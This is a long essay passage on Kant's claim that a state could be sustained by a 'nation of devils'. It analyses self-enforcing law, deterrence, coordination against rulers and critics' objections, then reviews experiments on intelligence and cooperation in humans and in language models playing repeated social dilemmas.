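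Basu calls a law that works in this way a *focal point*, meaning something that stands out to everyone and so helps each person predict what the others will do. According to an article in ThePrint on his argument, a law gets its power from ordinary people's beliefs, including their beliefs about what others believe, and has no power without them.

This view removes the need for a final guardian, because the captain may fear a minister, the minister may fear the voters, and the voters may fear the police. It also shows how fragile such an order could be among devils, since it could break down without any change in their character. If officers come to believe that captains no longer check on them, they stop issuing fines, and motorists who notice this speed up.

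### When citizens confront a ruler

The most dangerous official is the one who commands the police. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats defending citizens' rights against such an official as a coordination problem. Citizens can restrain a ruler if they act together, but each will hold back if they expect the others to. Weingast concludes that democracy is stable only if respecting its limits is in officials' own interest.

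Suppose a ruler wants to take 3 coins from the farmers and 3 from the traders. Resistance costs a group 1 coin and succeeds only if both groups resist. If both do, each loses 1 coin. If neither does, each loses 3. A group that resists alone loses 4, the coin it spent and the 3 that the ruler takes anyway. Each group therefore resists if it expects the other to, and submits otherwise. A ruler who expects both to resist has no reason to try taking the coins, so a believable threat to resist may cost the citizens nothing.

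A clever ruler would rob one group at a time. If he takes 3 coins only from the traders, the farmers lose 1 by helping them and nothing by standing aside. The traders, left alone, submit, and next year he can rob the farmers. Weingast notes that differences in the citizens' positions make the coordination problem hard to solve without some central direction. The farmers have a selfish reason to help only if refusing would leave them to face the ruler alone later, and if they care enough about that future. This is the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, with groups of citizens in place of the two neighbours.

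The citizens must also agree about what counts as an offence. Hadfield and Weingast model a society in which ordinary people do the punishing, by refusing to deal with an offender or damaging his reputation. These people need a motive to punish and a shared standard for when to do it. An institution can guide the whole society by stating that standard, but in their model this works only if the institution has features such as openness, stability, universality and clarity. Philosophers usually value these features for their fairness to the people under the law. They also matter to devils, because under a vague rule each devil has to worry that the others will read it differently and leave him to confront the ruler alone.

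Rules are also harder to enforce when citizens have poor information about their ruler. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) considers citizens who can remove a ruler only if enough of them rebel, but who each judge him from private evidence such as their own welfare. A poor harvest, for example, may look like theft by the government. If this evidence is unreliable, citizens will have to mount some wasteful rebellions to keep rulers from stealing. A public event, such as a ruler cancelling an election, can help them act together because they all see it on the same day and know that the others have seen it.

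Fichte designed an institution to provide such a signal. He wanted the people to hand power to a government rather than administer the law themselves in a direct democracy, because he expected them to let many crimes go unpunished and then turn on criminals with sudden fury. But a private person who called on the people to judge that government would count as a rebel, so Fichte gave the task of summoning them to a separate body, the *ephors*, named after the magistrates of ancient Sparta. Their only power was to suspend the whole government by declaring an *interdict*, a term he took from the medieval church, so they could not overrule individual decisions.

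Fichte's interdict would immediately turn officials into private persons. Nobody would have to obey their orders, and anyone who won a case before them could no longer rely on the judgment. It would also summon the people to decide between the government and the ephors. The losing side would be guilty of high treason, which would give the ephors a strong reason not to raise a false alarm and the government a strong reason to settle with them first. Fichte wanted large crowds to gather in several places in case the government resisted, and he insisted that the people must always be stronger than the government.

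He expected the people to judge fairly because their verdict would become law. If they excused an official who had robbed one citizen, they would be allowing officials to rob any of them. He also required the government to publish its decisions and follow its precedents, so that citizens could see when it contradicted itself.

The ephors address the coordination problem well, since an interdict is public and leaves no doubt about when to act. The proposal does less to keep the ephors honest. Fichte wanted them to be old and experienced, with high salaries and complete legal protection from the government. None of this would stop a devil from selling his silence to the government if the bribe exceeded his salary and he did not expect the people to find out. According to a note by Fichte's translator, Fichte later withdrew the proposal but still defended the idea behind it, saying that public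 opinion already served as an ephorate in civilised states. That answer is close to Basu's, and it leaves citizens with the coordination problem that the ephors were supposed to solve.

### Self-enforcing tyranny

A self-enforcing rule can be a bad one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent cheating is as self-enforcing as cooperation, since a devil who expects his neighbour to cheat every season can only lose by cooperating.

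Unfair bargains can last as well. Suppose the stronger-willed of the two devils openly takes his neighbour's crop every second season, and both cooperate in the seasons between. He averages 4 a season and his neighbour 1.5. With *δ* at 0.9 and all conduct visible, the neighbour still does best to comply, because the only alternative he expects is permanent conflict. At the start of a season when he will lose his crop, complying is worth about 14.2 to him and permanent conflict only 10. In a season of cooperation, complying is worth about 15.8, against 14 for cheating first.

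A tyranny can rest on the same kind of expectation. Its rule might be that everyone must obey the tyrant and punish anyone who disobeys, including anyone who refuses to punish. A guard who hates the tyrant will still arrest a dissenter if he expects the other guards to arrest him for refusing. Even if all the guards hate the tyrant, they may go on obeying him because none can safely be the first to stop.

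Even a tyrant may accept some limits, because he needs soldiers and ministers, and they will not serve him for promises he can freely break. If his supporters meet in a council where they learn how he has treated each of them and can desert him together, he has a selfish reason to keep his word to them. But he has no such reason to keep his word to people whose support he does not need, and he can still rob them.

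Kant needs more than order, because he wants a republic in which citizens are equal under the law. The mechanism in this section shows that a republic of devils could be stable, but it shows the same of a despotism. The outcome depends on what the devils expect of each other at the start, which self-interest alone does not settle.

### Where intelligence makes a difference

Kant requires the devils to have understanding but does not say how much. Greater intelligence could affect the calculations above in four places, and it does not always make the devils more likely to comply.

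Foresight makes rules easier to keep. In the example of the two farmers, a farmer does better by staying honest if *q* is greater than (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. A devil who puts a weight of 0.6 on the next season stays honest only if his neighbour would notice more than two thefts in three. At 0.9 the threshold is one in nine, and at 0.99 it is one in ninety-nine. A devil who sees further ahead may also understand that his own cheating will teach others to cheat. But a devil can see the future clearly without caring about it, for example if he plans to leave the country next week. Experiments can test whether more intelligent people cooperate more in repeated games.

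Concealment has the opposite effect because it lowers *p* and *q*. With *δ* at 0.9, a devil can make theft profitable by cutting his neighbour's chance of noticing from one in five to one in ten. The neighbour may be just as clever at setting traps, so the result depends on how skilled the cheat is compared with the people watching him.

An intelligent devil may also discover gains that nobody considered when setting the penalties. Suppose he finds a scheme that would bring him 12 in a single season instead of 5. Deterring him now requires at least an even chance that his neighbour will notice, where a one-in-nine chance was enough before. If the scheme brings more than 21, even certain detection will not deter him, because he gains more than he loses from the permanent end of his neighbour's cooperation. A loophole can be better still for him, because no penalty applies to a scheme that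 keeps to the letter of the law, and he can carry it out openly.

Finally, a devil can influence the people who enforce the rules or the rules themselves. If he can talk or bribe his way out of half his punishments, his neighbour has to notice two thefts in nine to deter him, instead of one. He may do better to have the law rewritten. Wallis observes in *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* that people and organisations always face a choice between playing under the rules and spending resources to change them. Fichte worried about the citizen who joins a plot against others, knowing that a later plot could target him, because he thinks, "I shall be smart enough to be always on the winning side". Fichte wanted a constitution that would make this thought impossible. A devil of ordinary ability would probably be wrong to think it, because the others are about as clever as he is, but one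 who could reliably persuade judges, divide his opponents and draft the laws might be right.

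## Would the state last if nobody in it had good will?

Penalties, repeated dealings and shared expectations can keep selfish agents obeying a rule as long as each expects the others to obey it. But a state also has to survive bad years, when crime spreads, the treasury cannot pay the police or one general becomes stronger than the rest. Critics of Kant's claim argue that a state needs citizens who would obey the law even when they had nothing to gain by it, and a nation of devils has none. Their objections suggest that the devils' state would cost far more to run than a human state and would collapse more easily, though they do not prove it impossible.

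### What willing obedience contributes

Pawlik makes the most direct objection in *Kants Volk von Teufeln und sein Staat* ("Kant's Nation of Devils and its State"). Kant justifies two kinds of legal coercion, prevention and punishment. Preventive coercion stops someone from interfering with another person's freedom, which Kant calls hindering a hindrance to freedom. Punishment is retribution for a crime. Pawlik argues that both presuppose a community in which most members accept the law voluntarily. He adds that a liberal legal order cannot survive in the long run unless the majority are loyal to it for its own sake, although no state can enforce such loyalty. He thinks Hegel had concepts for dealing with this problem that Kant lacked.

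Devils have no reason to obey when disobedience pays, and a simple model shows why it matters how many people do.

Suppose that 1,000 devils each have a chance to steal 100 coins on the same day. The police can investigate 50 thefts, they solve every case they investigate, and a thief they catch loses 400 coins. If *n* devils steal, and *n* is at least 50, each thief's chance of getting caught is 50/*n*. Theft does not pay as long as

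(50/*n*) × 400 > 100,

which means as long as *n* is below 200.

If every devil expects no one else to steal, none will, because the police would certainly catch a lone thief. But if each expects all the others to steal, he puts his chance of getting caught at one in twenty. His average loss would then be 20 coins, against a gain of 100, so he steals too. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and a rumour could be enough to shift the devils from the first to the second.

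Now suppose that 850 of the 1,000 would never steal because they think it wrong. Even if the other 150 all steal on the same day, the police catch one in three and a thief loses 133 coins on average, so no rumour can start a crime wave. A nation of only devils would be as secure only if its police could investigate more than 250 thefts a day, five times as many as before.

Pawlik is therefore right that willing obedience helps a state a great deal. But the model also shows that policing can substitute for it, so the model does not support his stronger claim that a legal order must eventually fail without a loyal majority. A state of devils would have to pay for many more police and find ways to make those police watch one another.

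### Impunity and the ceiling on punishment

Bark goes further, arguing that for Clohesy's devils, who can calculate but have no grasp of duty, crime would be the better choice whenever they had the slightest chance of escaping punishment. The first crime, he argues, would probably set off others until the legal order broke down. To prevent this, the law would have to work as reliably as a law of nature. The legislator and judge would need almost divine knowledge and power and would have to punish even trivial offences harshly, and Clohesy's patient lawgiver would start to look like a sadistic despot.

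The deterrence calculation does not support such a strong conclusion, because a large enough penalty deters theft even when the thief has a good chance of escaping. One theft also does not make the next one profitable, since theft in the model becomes profitable only when about 200 devils steal at once.

Bark's worry applies again once penalties are capped. *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?* (2025), a chapter on the ethical foundations of Kant's legal philosophy, points out that Kant requires punishment to be proportionate to the crime. The state may not threaten draconian sentences, even where they would prevent more crime. It may not threaten torturers with torture. It also cannot set heavier penalties for people who enjoy taking risks, because it does not know who they are and doing so would mean different laws for different citizens.

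A proportionate penalty like Fichte's makes a thief give back what he took and lose as much again. It deters a devil only if the police catch more than half of all thieves. They might manage this with burglars, but they would be unlikely to catch that many officials who take bribes, since neither party wants to report it. Informers and searches would help, but they would somewhat reduce the freedom that a republic exists to protect. A state of devils therefore has to accept harsher penalties than Kant allows, closer surveillance than a free people would tolerate, or a lot of crime.

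Human states have the same choice. According to the chapter, deterrence can never be perfect, or nobody would ever break a law. But many people will pass up an opportunity for crime that the police have missed, while a devil who notices one will always take it.

### Could devils deserve punishment?

The chapter's main argument is about justice rather than deterrence. People usually commit crimes because they expect to profit. If profit were the only motive they could act on, a thief who ended up in prison would merely have miscalculated, and nobody deserves prison for miscalculating. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant imagines people who value everything by the gratification it promises. He says they could accuse one another of folly, but never of baseness or malice.

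On this argument, a criminal can deserve punishment only if he could have obeyed the law when doing so seemed against his interests. Only respect for the law could have motivated him to do that. The state has to assume that he can act on this motive, whether or not he ever does. Pawlik requires much more, since he thinks most citizens must actually accept the law.

Devils have no respect for the law, so they seem to be a counterexample. *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?* answers that the pain a state inflicted on a devil would be neither deserved nor undeserved. Devils could still keep a state because it served their interests, much as Hobbes thought people do. Their state would not have the moral authority of a human one, and they would have had no duty to found it. But if devils understand the moral law, as Bark thinks, they can deserve punishment just as people can.

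The dispute matters for understanding Kant's theory of law, but it hardly affects whether the state would last, because a fine deters a devil whether or not he deserves it.

### Cheats who keep their secret

Hobbes described a character, the Foole, who reasons that if self-interest is a good reason to accept common rules, it is an equally good reason to break them when that benefits him. In *Kant's Two Solutions to the Free Rider Problem*, Piper (2012) says Hobbes replied that the Foole would bring punishment and ostracism on himself by declaring his intentions. Piper objects that a rational Foole would break the rules secretly. She thinks the real danger to a society comes from the hypocrite who upholds the rules in public and violates them in private, which is how Kant describes a devil.

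Piper finds in Kant two replies to the free rider, and neither depends on catching him. The first is that the free rider contradicts himself, because he wants a rule to hold for everybody and also wants an exception for himself. The second concerns promises. Piper argues that a society could survive universal lying, since people would learn to discount or decode what others told them. But if nobody ever kept a promise, promises would raise no expectations, and nobody could gain anything by making one. Keeping promises is therefore a duty that allows no exceptions.

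A devil could agree with all of this and go on cheating, because he wants to promise falsely himself while everyone else keeps their word. Piper admits that people driven by self-interest seldom change course when shown that they are irrational. Free riders, she writes, "do not mind looking ridiculous, as long as they get what they want". Criticism only drives them to hide their cheating better.

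Her account of how free riding spreads is a more serious threat to Kant's claim. Each betrayal teaches the victim that he cannot rely on what people say, and he adapts by becoming less reliable himself. In a state that is corrupt at every level, people have to concentrate on immediate survival and lose sight of the long-term consequences of their actions. But seeing those consequences is the one ability Kant requires of his devils. They might begin with enough understanding to keep a state and then lose that understanding by living in a badly run one.

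Kant could reply that he stipulates understanding, so a population that lost it would no longer be the one he was describing. This saves the claim but narrows it to devils who keep their understanding under hardship. Such devils would have a reason to stop corruption early, though each would prefer that someone else take the risk. Piper notes that where free riding is rampant, those who benefit from it are hostile and vengeful toward whistle-blowers. A devil would expose corruption only for a reward that outweighed this hostility. The state would have to pay informers generously and also catch those who invented accusations for the money.

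### A peace or a cease-fire?

Kant says that a treaty is only a cease-fire if the parties sign it with a secret reservation, because it just postpones hostilities. A real peace removes the existing causes of a future war, including those the parties have not yet noticed. By this standard, a constitution among devils looks like a cease-fire, because every devil accepts it with a secret reservation in his own favour.

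Kant draws a similar contrast in a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* that Piper discusses. When two sides fight, one wins, both boast of the victory, and an authority imposes an insecure peace. When they go to court, the verdict settles the source of the dispute and the peace can last. But a devil who loses in court does not respect the verdict. He complies because the court is stronger than he is, and he will reopen the dispute if that changes.

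Suppose a self-interested general earns 10 coins a season under the constitution and values each season's pay at 0.9 times the pay of the season before. His position is then worth 100 coins to him. A successful coup would be worth 300, and a failed one would leave him with nothing, so he stays loyal as long as his chance of success is below one in three. If a rival dies and his chance rises to one in two, he attempts the coup, even though neither his character nor his opinion of the constitution has changed. A general who thought the coup wrong would stay loyal in both cases.

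The same difficulty arises, less obviously, with judges. A judge who ignores the plain words of a statute risks reversal or dismissal, so a selfish judge will usually apply it. But suppose a river has changed course and two farmers both claim the land it has left dry. The statute does not cover the case, and nobody will penalise the judge for either decision. A judge who treats the law as a standard for his own decisions still has a reason to look for the better answer, but a devil uses the law only to predict what will get him into trouble. Since neither ruling will, he sells his decision to the richer farmer. If judges do this often enough, poorer farmers will stop going to court and will defend their fields by force instead.

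Good design can reduce both risks. A state can divide its army among three generals who distrust one another, which may keep each one's chance of success below a third. It can choose judges for each case by lot, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe, and make them publish their reasons. These measures don't depend on good will, but someone has to maintain them, and three generals who are each too weak to stage a coup might be strong enough together. A nation of devils would have to keep adjusting its constitution as power shifted, and the devils who gained from each shift would resist.

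### Where could loyalty come from?

If a state benefits from loyalty but cannot compel it, the loyalty must have some other source. At the Catholic Academy in Bavaria in January 2004, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, who later became pope, debated the moral foundations that a liberal state needs before politics begins.

Koch (2019), in *Polis und Kosmos*, explains that Habermas thought people could justify a liberal constitution without relying on religion or metaphysics. Habermas conceded, however, that citizens might accept this justification and still lack the will to take part in politics or act for the common good. He thought religious traditions could help supply that will. Ratzinger gave faith a larger role, as protection against the dangers of reason, such as the atomic bomb. He also accepted that reason must purge faith of fanaticism.

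Koch thinks neither remedy works. A deep faith may free people to refuse unjust orders, but such people have always been few, and in Germany they were too few to prevent the Holocaust. A shared Christian culture reaches many more people, but large numbers of educated, public-spirited Germans with that background helped destroy their democracy from 1933 onwards.

Koch's example also complicates Pawlik's case. Citizens who care about something beyond their own interests can make a state more stable, but they may be loyal to a nation or a leader rather than to a just constitution. Devils would never sacrifice themselves for a criminal government, but they would serve one for pay. And for Kant's claim to hold, they must sustain a republic, not merely desert a failing tyranny.

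Koch finds better safeguards in Kant's own work. One is that there are many separate states, so people can leave a bad one. This could work among devils, because a ruler who drives out his taxpayers becomes poorer. But a selfish ruler may close the border instead, and neighbouring states of devils would admit only the refugees they could profit from.

The other safeguard is moral. In the *Religion*, Kant describes an *ethical commonwealth*, a community of all human beings who live under moral laws without coercion. A state cannot force anyone to join, because membership must be free, and Kant says that citizens of an existing state are legally entitled to stay outside. He therefore recognised a moral bond that law cannot enforce, but he assigned it to humanity as a whole and did not make the state depend on it. The passage fits his claim about devils, who could be citizens for ever without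 joining the ethical commonwealth, but it does not show that their state would survive.

### Can rules made for devils weaken good will?

Kant expected a good constitution to improve its citizens' morals. This is not guaranteed, because Kant sees no necessary connection between a good citizen and a good person, as Surprenant emphasises in *Kant on the Virtues of a Free Society*. A state that treats all its citizens as potential criminals might even make their morals worse by teaching honest people to think like devils.

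Hegel gave one reason to fear this in his *Philosophy of Right* (1820). He complained that a theory which bases punishment on threats treats a man like a dog threatened with a stick. He added that a threat may provoke a man to prove his freedom by defying it. Koch's reading of Kant suggests another reason. He argues that I can place only myself under a moral demand. When other people back the demand with blame or exclusion, they turn it into a rule of propriety that I follow to keep their good opinion. Similarly, someone who used to keep a rule from conscience might come to see a fine as the price of breaking it, and decide he can afford it.

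Even a small change of this kind could matter. In the earlier model, 850 conscientious citizens made a crime wave impossible. Suppose that intrusive new policing leads 100 of them to decide whether to steal by what it would cost them. If all 250 possible thieves now steal on the same day, the police can catch only one in five. The average loss is 80 coins, so theft pays and a crime wave is possible again. But if the same measures let the police investigate 63 thefts instead of 50, the average loss rises to just over 100 coins and a crime wave remains impossible. Whether a penalty strengthens a state depends on how much crime it deters and how much good will it destroys.

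Penalties can also protect good will. Kant thought that people need some assurance about how others will behave if they are to respect the law, and penalties provide it. An honest taxpayer may become less honest if he sees his neighbours evade tax and go unpunished. We cannot work out from Kant's principles which effect is larger, because that depends on the penalty and on the people who face it.

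This is an objection to designing human constitutions as if everybody were a devil, not to Kant's claim about devils, who have no good will to lose. A state designed that way might erode its citizens' good will and then need all the extra police that the design required.

### Possibility and permanence

Kant may never have meant to recommend such a design. *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?* reads the passage as a reply to August Wilhelm Rehberg, who had accused Kant of utopianism in a 1794 article, and suggests that Kant exaggerated. To answer Rehberg, he needed to show only that a republic is possible without angels. Bark also does not claim that the devils' state would be stable, and acknowledges the objection that it might need at least a minimal shared idea of the good.

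Whether Kant's claim holds, as a claim about what is possible, depends on how successful the state must be. Taken literally, his fourth condition, that the devils' evil intentions must not show in their public conduct, requires near-perfect enforcement, because a devil will commit every crime he expects to benefit from. But the existing states that Kant cites as evidence also fall short of that standard. If the devils' state only has to match them, it can tolerate some undetected crime. It needs enough police to make theft unprofitable even when many devils are tempted at once, and officials who would each lose by ceasing to cooperate with the others.

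So the claim does not fail outright, and only the literal reading requires near-perfect enforcement. It is harder to defend the idea that such a state would be permanent. The devils' state can last while its police are numerous enough and its generals are evenly matched, but when either condition fails, nobody has a reason to keep the rules until somebody restores that condition. Human states also fall to crime waves and coups, but they sometimes survive because a judge refuses a bribe he could safely have taken, or a general turns down a coup that would probably have succeeded.

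## Does greater intelligence help agents see the sense of cooperating under rules?

More intelligent people cooperate more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, at least when the game is likely to last long enough for cooperation to benefit them. Language models show no consistent pattern like this. Some capable models cooperate more often than people do, while others hardly ever cooperate. Which company trained a model is a better predictor of its behavior than its reasoning ability is. Neither the people nor the models in these experiments are Kant's devils, so the results are limited evidence about his claim.

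### Test scores and cooperation

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run with students from 1959 to 2003 and compared the cooperation rate in each with the university's average score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average, and the result held up under a variety of statistical checks. Jones connects it with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's advice that players who want cooperation should be patient and perceptive. Both traits helped the two farmers in the earlier example keep their bargain.

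The comparison is suggestive, but it uses each university's average SAT score rather than the scores of the students who took part. Universities with high scores also tend to have richer students with better schooling, who may know one another or expect to meet again. Any of these differences could make them more cooperative. To isolate the effect of intelligence, researchers had to measure it in the players themselves.

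### Sorting the players

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested people and divided them into groups of higher and lower intelligence that were otherwise very similar. Two days later, the participants played games within their own group. After each round, pairs continued or stopped at random.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Proto and colleagues (2016) give the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 48 each, and two who cheat get 25 each. If only one cheats, he gets 50 and the other gets 12. Cheating a cooperative partner gains a player 2 points once and can lose him 23 points in every later round. By the calculation used for the farmers, cooperating is worthwhile if 48 ≥ 50 − 25*δ*, so a selfish player needs to give the next round a weight of only 0.08. The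 risk that his partner will cheat is a stronger reason not to cooperate than the gain from cheating a cooperative partner, because cooperating with a cheat earns him 13 points less than cheating back.

Many players found the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma hard, though it should be easy for devils with understanding. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) report in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the more and less intelligent groups began with similar cooperation rates. Cooperation then rose to almost 100 per cent in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. The similar starts suggest that the more intelligent players learned the value of cooperation by playing with each other rather than deducing it from the instructions.

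When the experimenters made each game less likely to continue, the more intelligent groups no longer cooperated more than the others. This is the best evidence that they had cooperated out of prudence, because if intelligent people were simply kinder, they should have cooperated more in the short games too. Agreeable and conscientious players also cooperated more at first, but the effect of both traits was temporary, while the effect of intelligence lasted.

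Drawing on psychological research on *goal neglect*, Proto and colleagues suspected that less intelligent players often know what they should do but fail to do it. In one experiment on goal neglect, people watched a series of pairs of letters and numbers and had to read out any letter on the right. A minus sign meant they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores tended to ignore the sign, although they could state the rule if asked. A player who neglects his goal like this will take an extra 2 points now and lose 23 in each later round. The theory predicts a difference between the groups only in games that offer such a temptation, and intelligence did have a strong effect in those games.

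If goal neglect explains the results, Kant's devils need both to understand why they should cooperate under rules and to act on that understanding when a small gain is within reach. A devil might fully understand that theft will ruin him and still take a purse left on a table.

Intelligent people do not always behave as prudent devils would. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to a second, who decides how much to send back. If they play only once, a selfish second player returns nothing, so a selfish first player sends nothing. Yet in an experiment that Proto and colleagues describe, people with higher intelligence scores sent more. As second players, they returned more than others did when their partner had been generous, and less when their partner had not. Intelligent groups may therefore cooperate partly because their members habitually treat others as they have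 been treated, even when they gain nothing by it.

The results also come from players of similar ability. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, showed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players learned each other's intelligence, because the more able trusted less able partners less. They also studied a game in which both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, disclosure made coordination harder, because the more able players tried to force their preferred one. Clever players may see that they need each other's cooperation, but a player who thinks himself cleverer than his partner is more inclined to distrust him or try to impose his own preference.

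### Moving to a group with penalties

A prisoner's dilemma has no rules beyond those that two players enforce on each other. Economists use the *public goods game* to study larger groups. Each of *N* players receives *e* tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *α*, which is greater than 1 but smaller than *N*, and divides it equally among all players, whatever they gave. If player *i* gives *c*ᵢ and the whole group gives *C*, he ends up with

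*e* − *c*ᵢ + *αC*/*N*.

A player gets back only *α*/*N* of each token he gives, so he earns the most by giving nothing. But the group gains from every token given. With 12 players (*N*), 20 tokens each and a factor (*α*) of 1.6, everyone gets 32 if all give everything and 20 if nobody gives anything. A free rider among 11 full contributors gets about 49. When people play this game repeatedly without penalties, their contributions usually start fairly high and then fall.

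Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes an experiment that he had published a year earlier with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. They had 84 people, in seven populations of 12, play this game for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between two groups. In one, members saw what the others had given and could then spend tokens to punish or reward them. Each token spent took 3 away from another member or gave him 1. The other group had neither penalties nor rewards. Everyone received another 20 tokens a round for this second stage, so each player earned 52 if everyone contributed fully and no one punished, and 40 if no one contributed.

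At first, only 36.9 per cent of players chose the group with penalties. They earned 38.1 on average in the first round, against 44.4 in the other group, because they spent so much on punishing one another. But free riders soon made others in the group without penalties less willing to contribute. From the fifth round on, generous contributors in the group with penalties earned more than free riders in the other group. By the last round, 92.9 per cent of players had moved to the group with penalties, where they gave 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average, while the few who remained in the other group gave nothing.

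The behaviour of people who changed groups fits Kant's argument especially well. Of those who moved to the group with penalties, 27.1 per cent went from giving nothing in one round to giving everything in the next. They can hardly have become better people between rounds, but the penalties gave them a reason to act as if they had. In a full group of 12, a player who keeps all his tokens ends up about 17.3 tokens ahead of one who gives them all. Each punishment token takes 3 tokens from him, so six are enough to remove the gain, and the 11 other members can supply them for about half a token each.

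Each of those 11 would still rather let the others pay. The experimenters hid the players' identities, so nobody could earn a reputation for being tough. Gürerk concludes that people who wanted only to maximise their own payoff would have contributed to avoid punishment and never punished anyone themselves. But 62.9 per cent of newcomers always punished immediately after moving into the group. He mostly credits the early rounds to a minority, about 15 per cent of all players, who contributed generously and punished free riders at considerable cost to themselves. Later arrivals followed the same practice, but by then punishing cost little because hardly anyone still needed it.

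The guardian problem arises again here, because selfishness explains why people moved towards the rules once they saw that they would benefit from them, but not who enforced the rules. The early punishers resemble the honest intervenors that Hurwicz thought well-functioning societies rely on. They may have acted from anger rather than from good will in Kant's sense, but a prudent devil would not have acted from either motive.

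Nobody measured the players' intelligence, but a follow-up experiment tested something close to it, knowing the consequences in advance. Before new players made their first choice, Gürerk told them how earlier sessions had gone. These players were less reluctant to join the group with penalties, reached full cooperation sooner and wasted less on punishment. They could skip some of the trial and error, and a devil intelligent enough to work out the consequences himself might skip it too.

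Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five laboratories met all three of their criteria for a successful replication. At the end, only 63.9 per cent of players in Oxford were in the group with penalties, and members of that group were not earning significantly more than the others in either Oxford or Warsaw. Valencia met the criteria, but its players gave an average of only 10.7 of 20 tokens in the last round, even though 91.7 per cent had chosen the group with penalties. The main finding therefore holds beyond the original German laboratory, but penalties do not guarantee the nearly perfect compliance seen in the original experiment.

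### Current language models in the prisoner's dilemma

People increasingly use language models as agents that negotiate and buy things for them, so researchers have begun to test models on the same games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. His prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs from the example of the two farmers, and he told the models it would last ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the game once.

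The models differed far less in strategic skill, for example in games that reward guessing what others will guess. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for the newer GPT-5 Nano, but it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over four generations of Google's Gemini Flash models. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small ones about 40 per cent. The fall in OpenAI's figures suggests that greater ability does not by itself lead models to cooperate.

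Differences in opponents may explain some of these gaps. Affonso had 16 mostly small models play each other and a set of fixed strategies, while nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once each. But opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's score, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time when its partner had just cooperated.

Constant cheating is also poor strategy. *Tit-for-tat*, one of the fixed opponents, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, a player who always cheats against it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. One who always cooperates gets 30. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond, which earns 32. A devil with understanding would choose this plan, but GPT-5 Nano played very differently.

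Google's Gemini 3 Pro came much closer to behaving like one of Kant's devils. It cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. In the text it wrote before choosing, words such as "trust" and "reputation" gave way to "strategic" and "defect" in the last round. The model succeeded partly because its opponents were fixed programs. Two players who both reasoned this way and knew which round was the last would never cooperate.

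Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth round, when people usually cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Affonso thinks training may have made cooperation an end in itself for this model, but admits that it may simply not tend to reason backwards from the last round. His other figures suggest an explanation in between, that the model reciprocated to the end, much as the more intelligent people did in the trust game. It cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner had cheated. If about six in ten of its opponents cooperated in the ninth round, this habit alone would produce a rate of about 57 per cent in the tenth. Whichever explanation is right, the model gave up points that one of Kant's devils would have taken.

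### Does more reasoning make models more selfish?

Reasoning models are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers introduced them to solve harder problems in fields such as mathematics. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in a four-player public goods game. Each player had to keep or give away its whole endowment, and the experimenters doubled whatever the players gave.

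OpenAI's GPT-4o gave in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made the same model work through 15 steps first, it gave in about a third of them, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave in only 20. Other developers' models moved in the same direction but by very different amounts:

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
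| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

In a game played only once, a clever devil would keep everything, because each point he gives returns only half a point to him, so his refusal to give doesn't show a failure of understanding. Repeated play is a better test of whether reasoning helps players see the value of cooperation. Li and Shirado therefore had groups of four models play ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free riding on them, but those partners then cooperated less, and the whole group earned less.

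The contrast with the more intelligent human groups is striking, but the two experiments differ. In a two-player game, a player can punish a cheat by cheating back. In a group of four, a player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as well as the free rider. People's contributions also tend to fall in such games. One should see how the models behave when penalties are available before blaming their reasoning.

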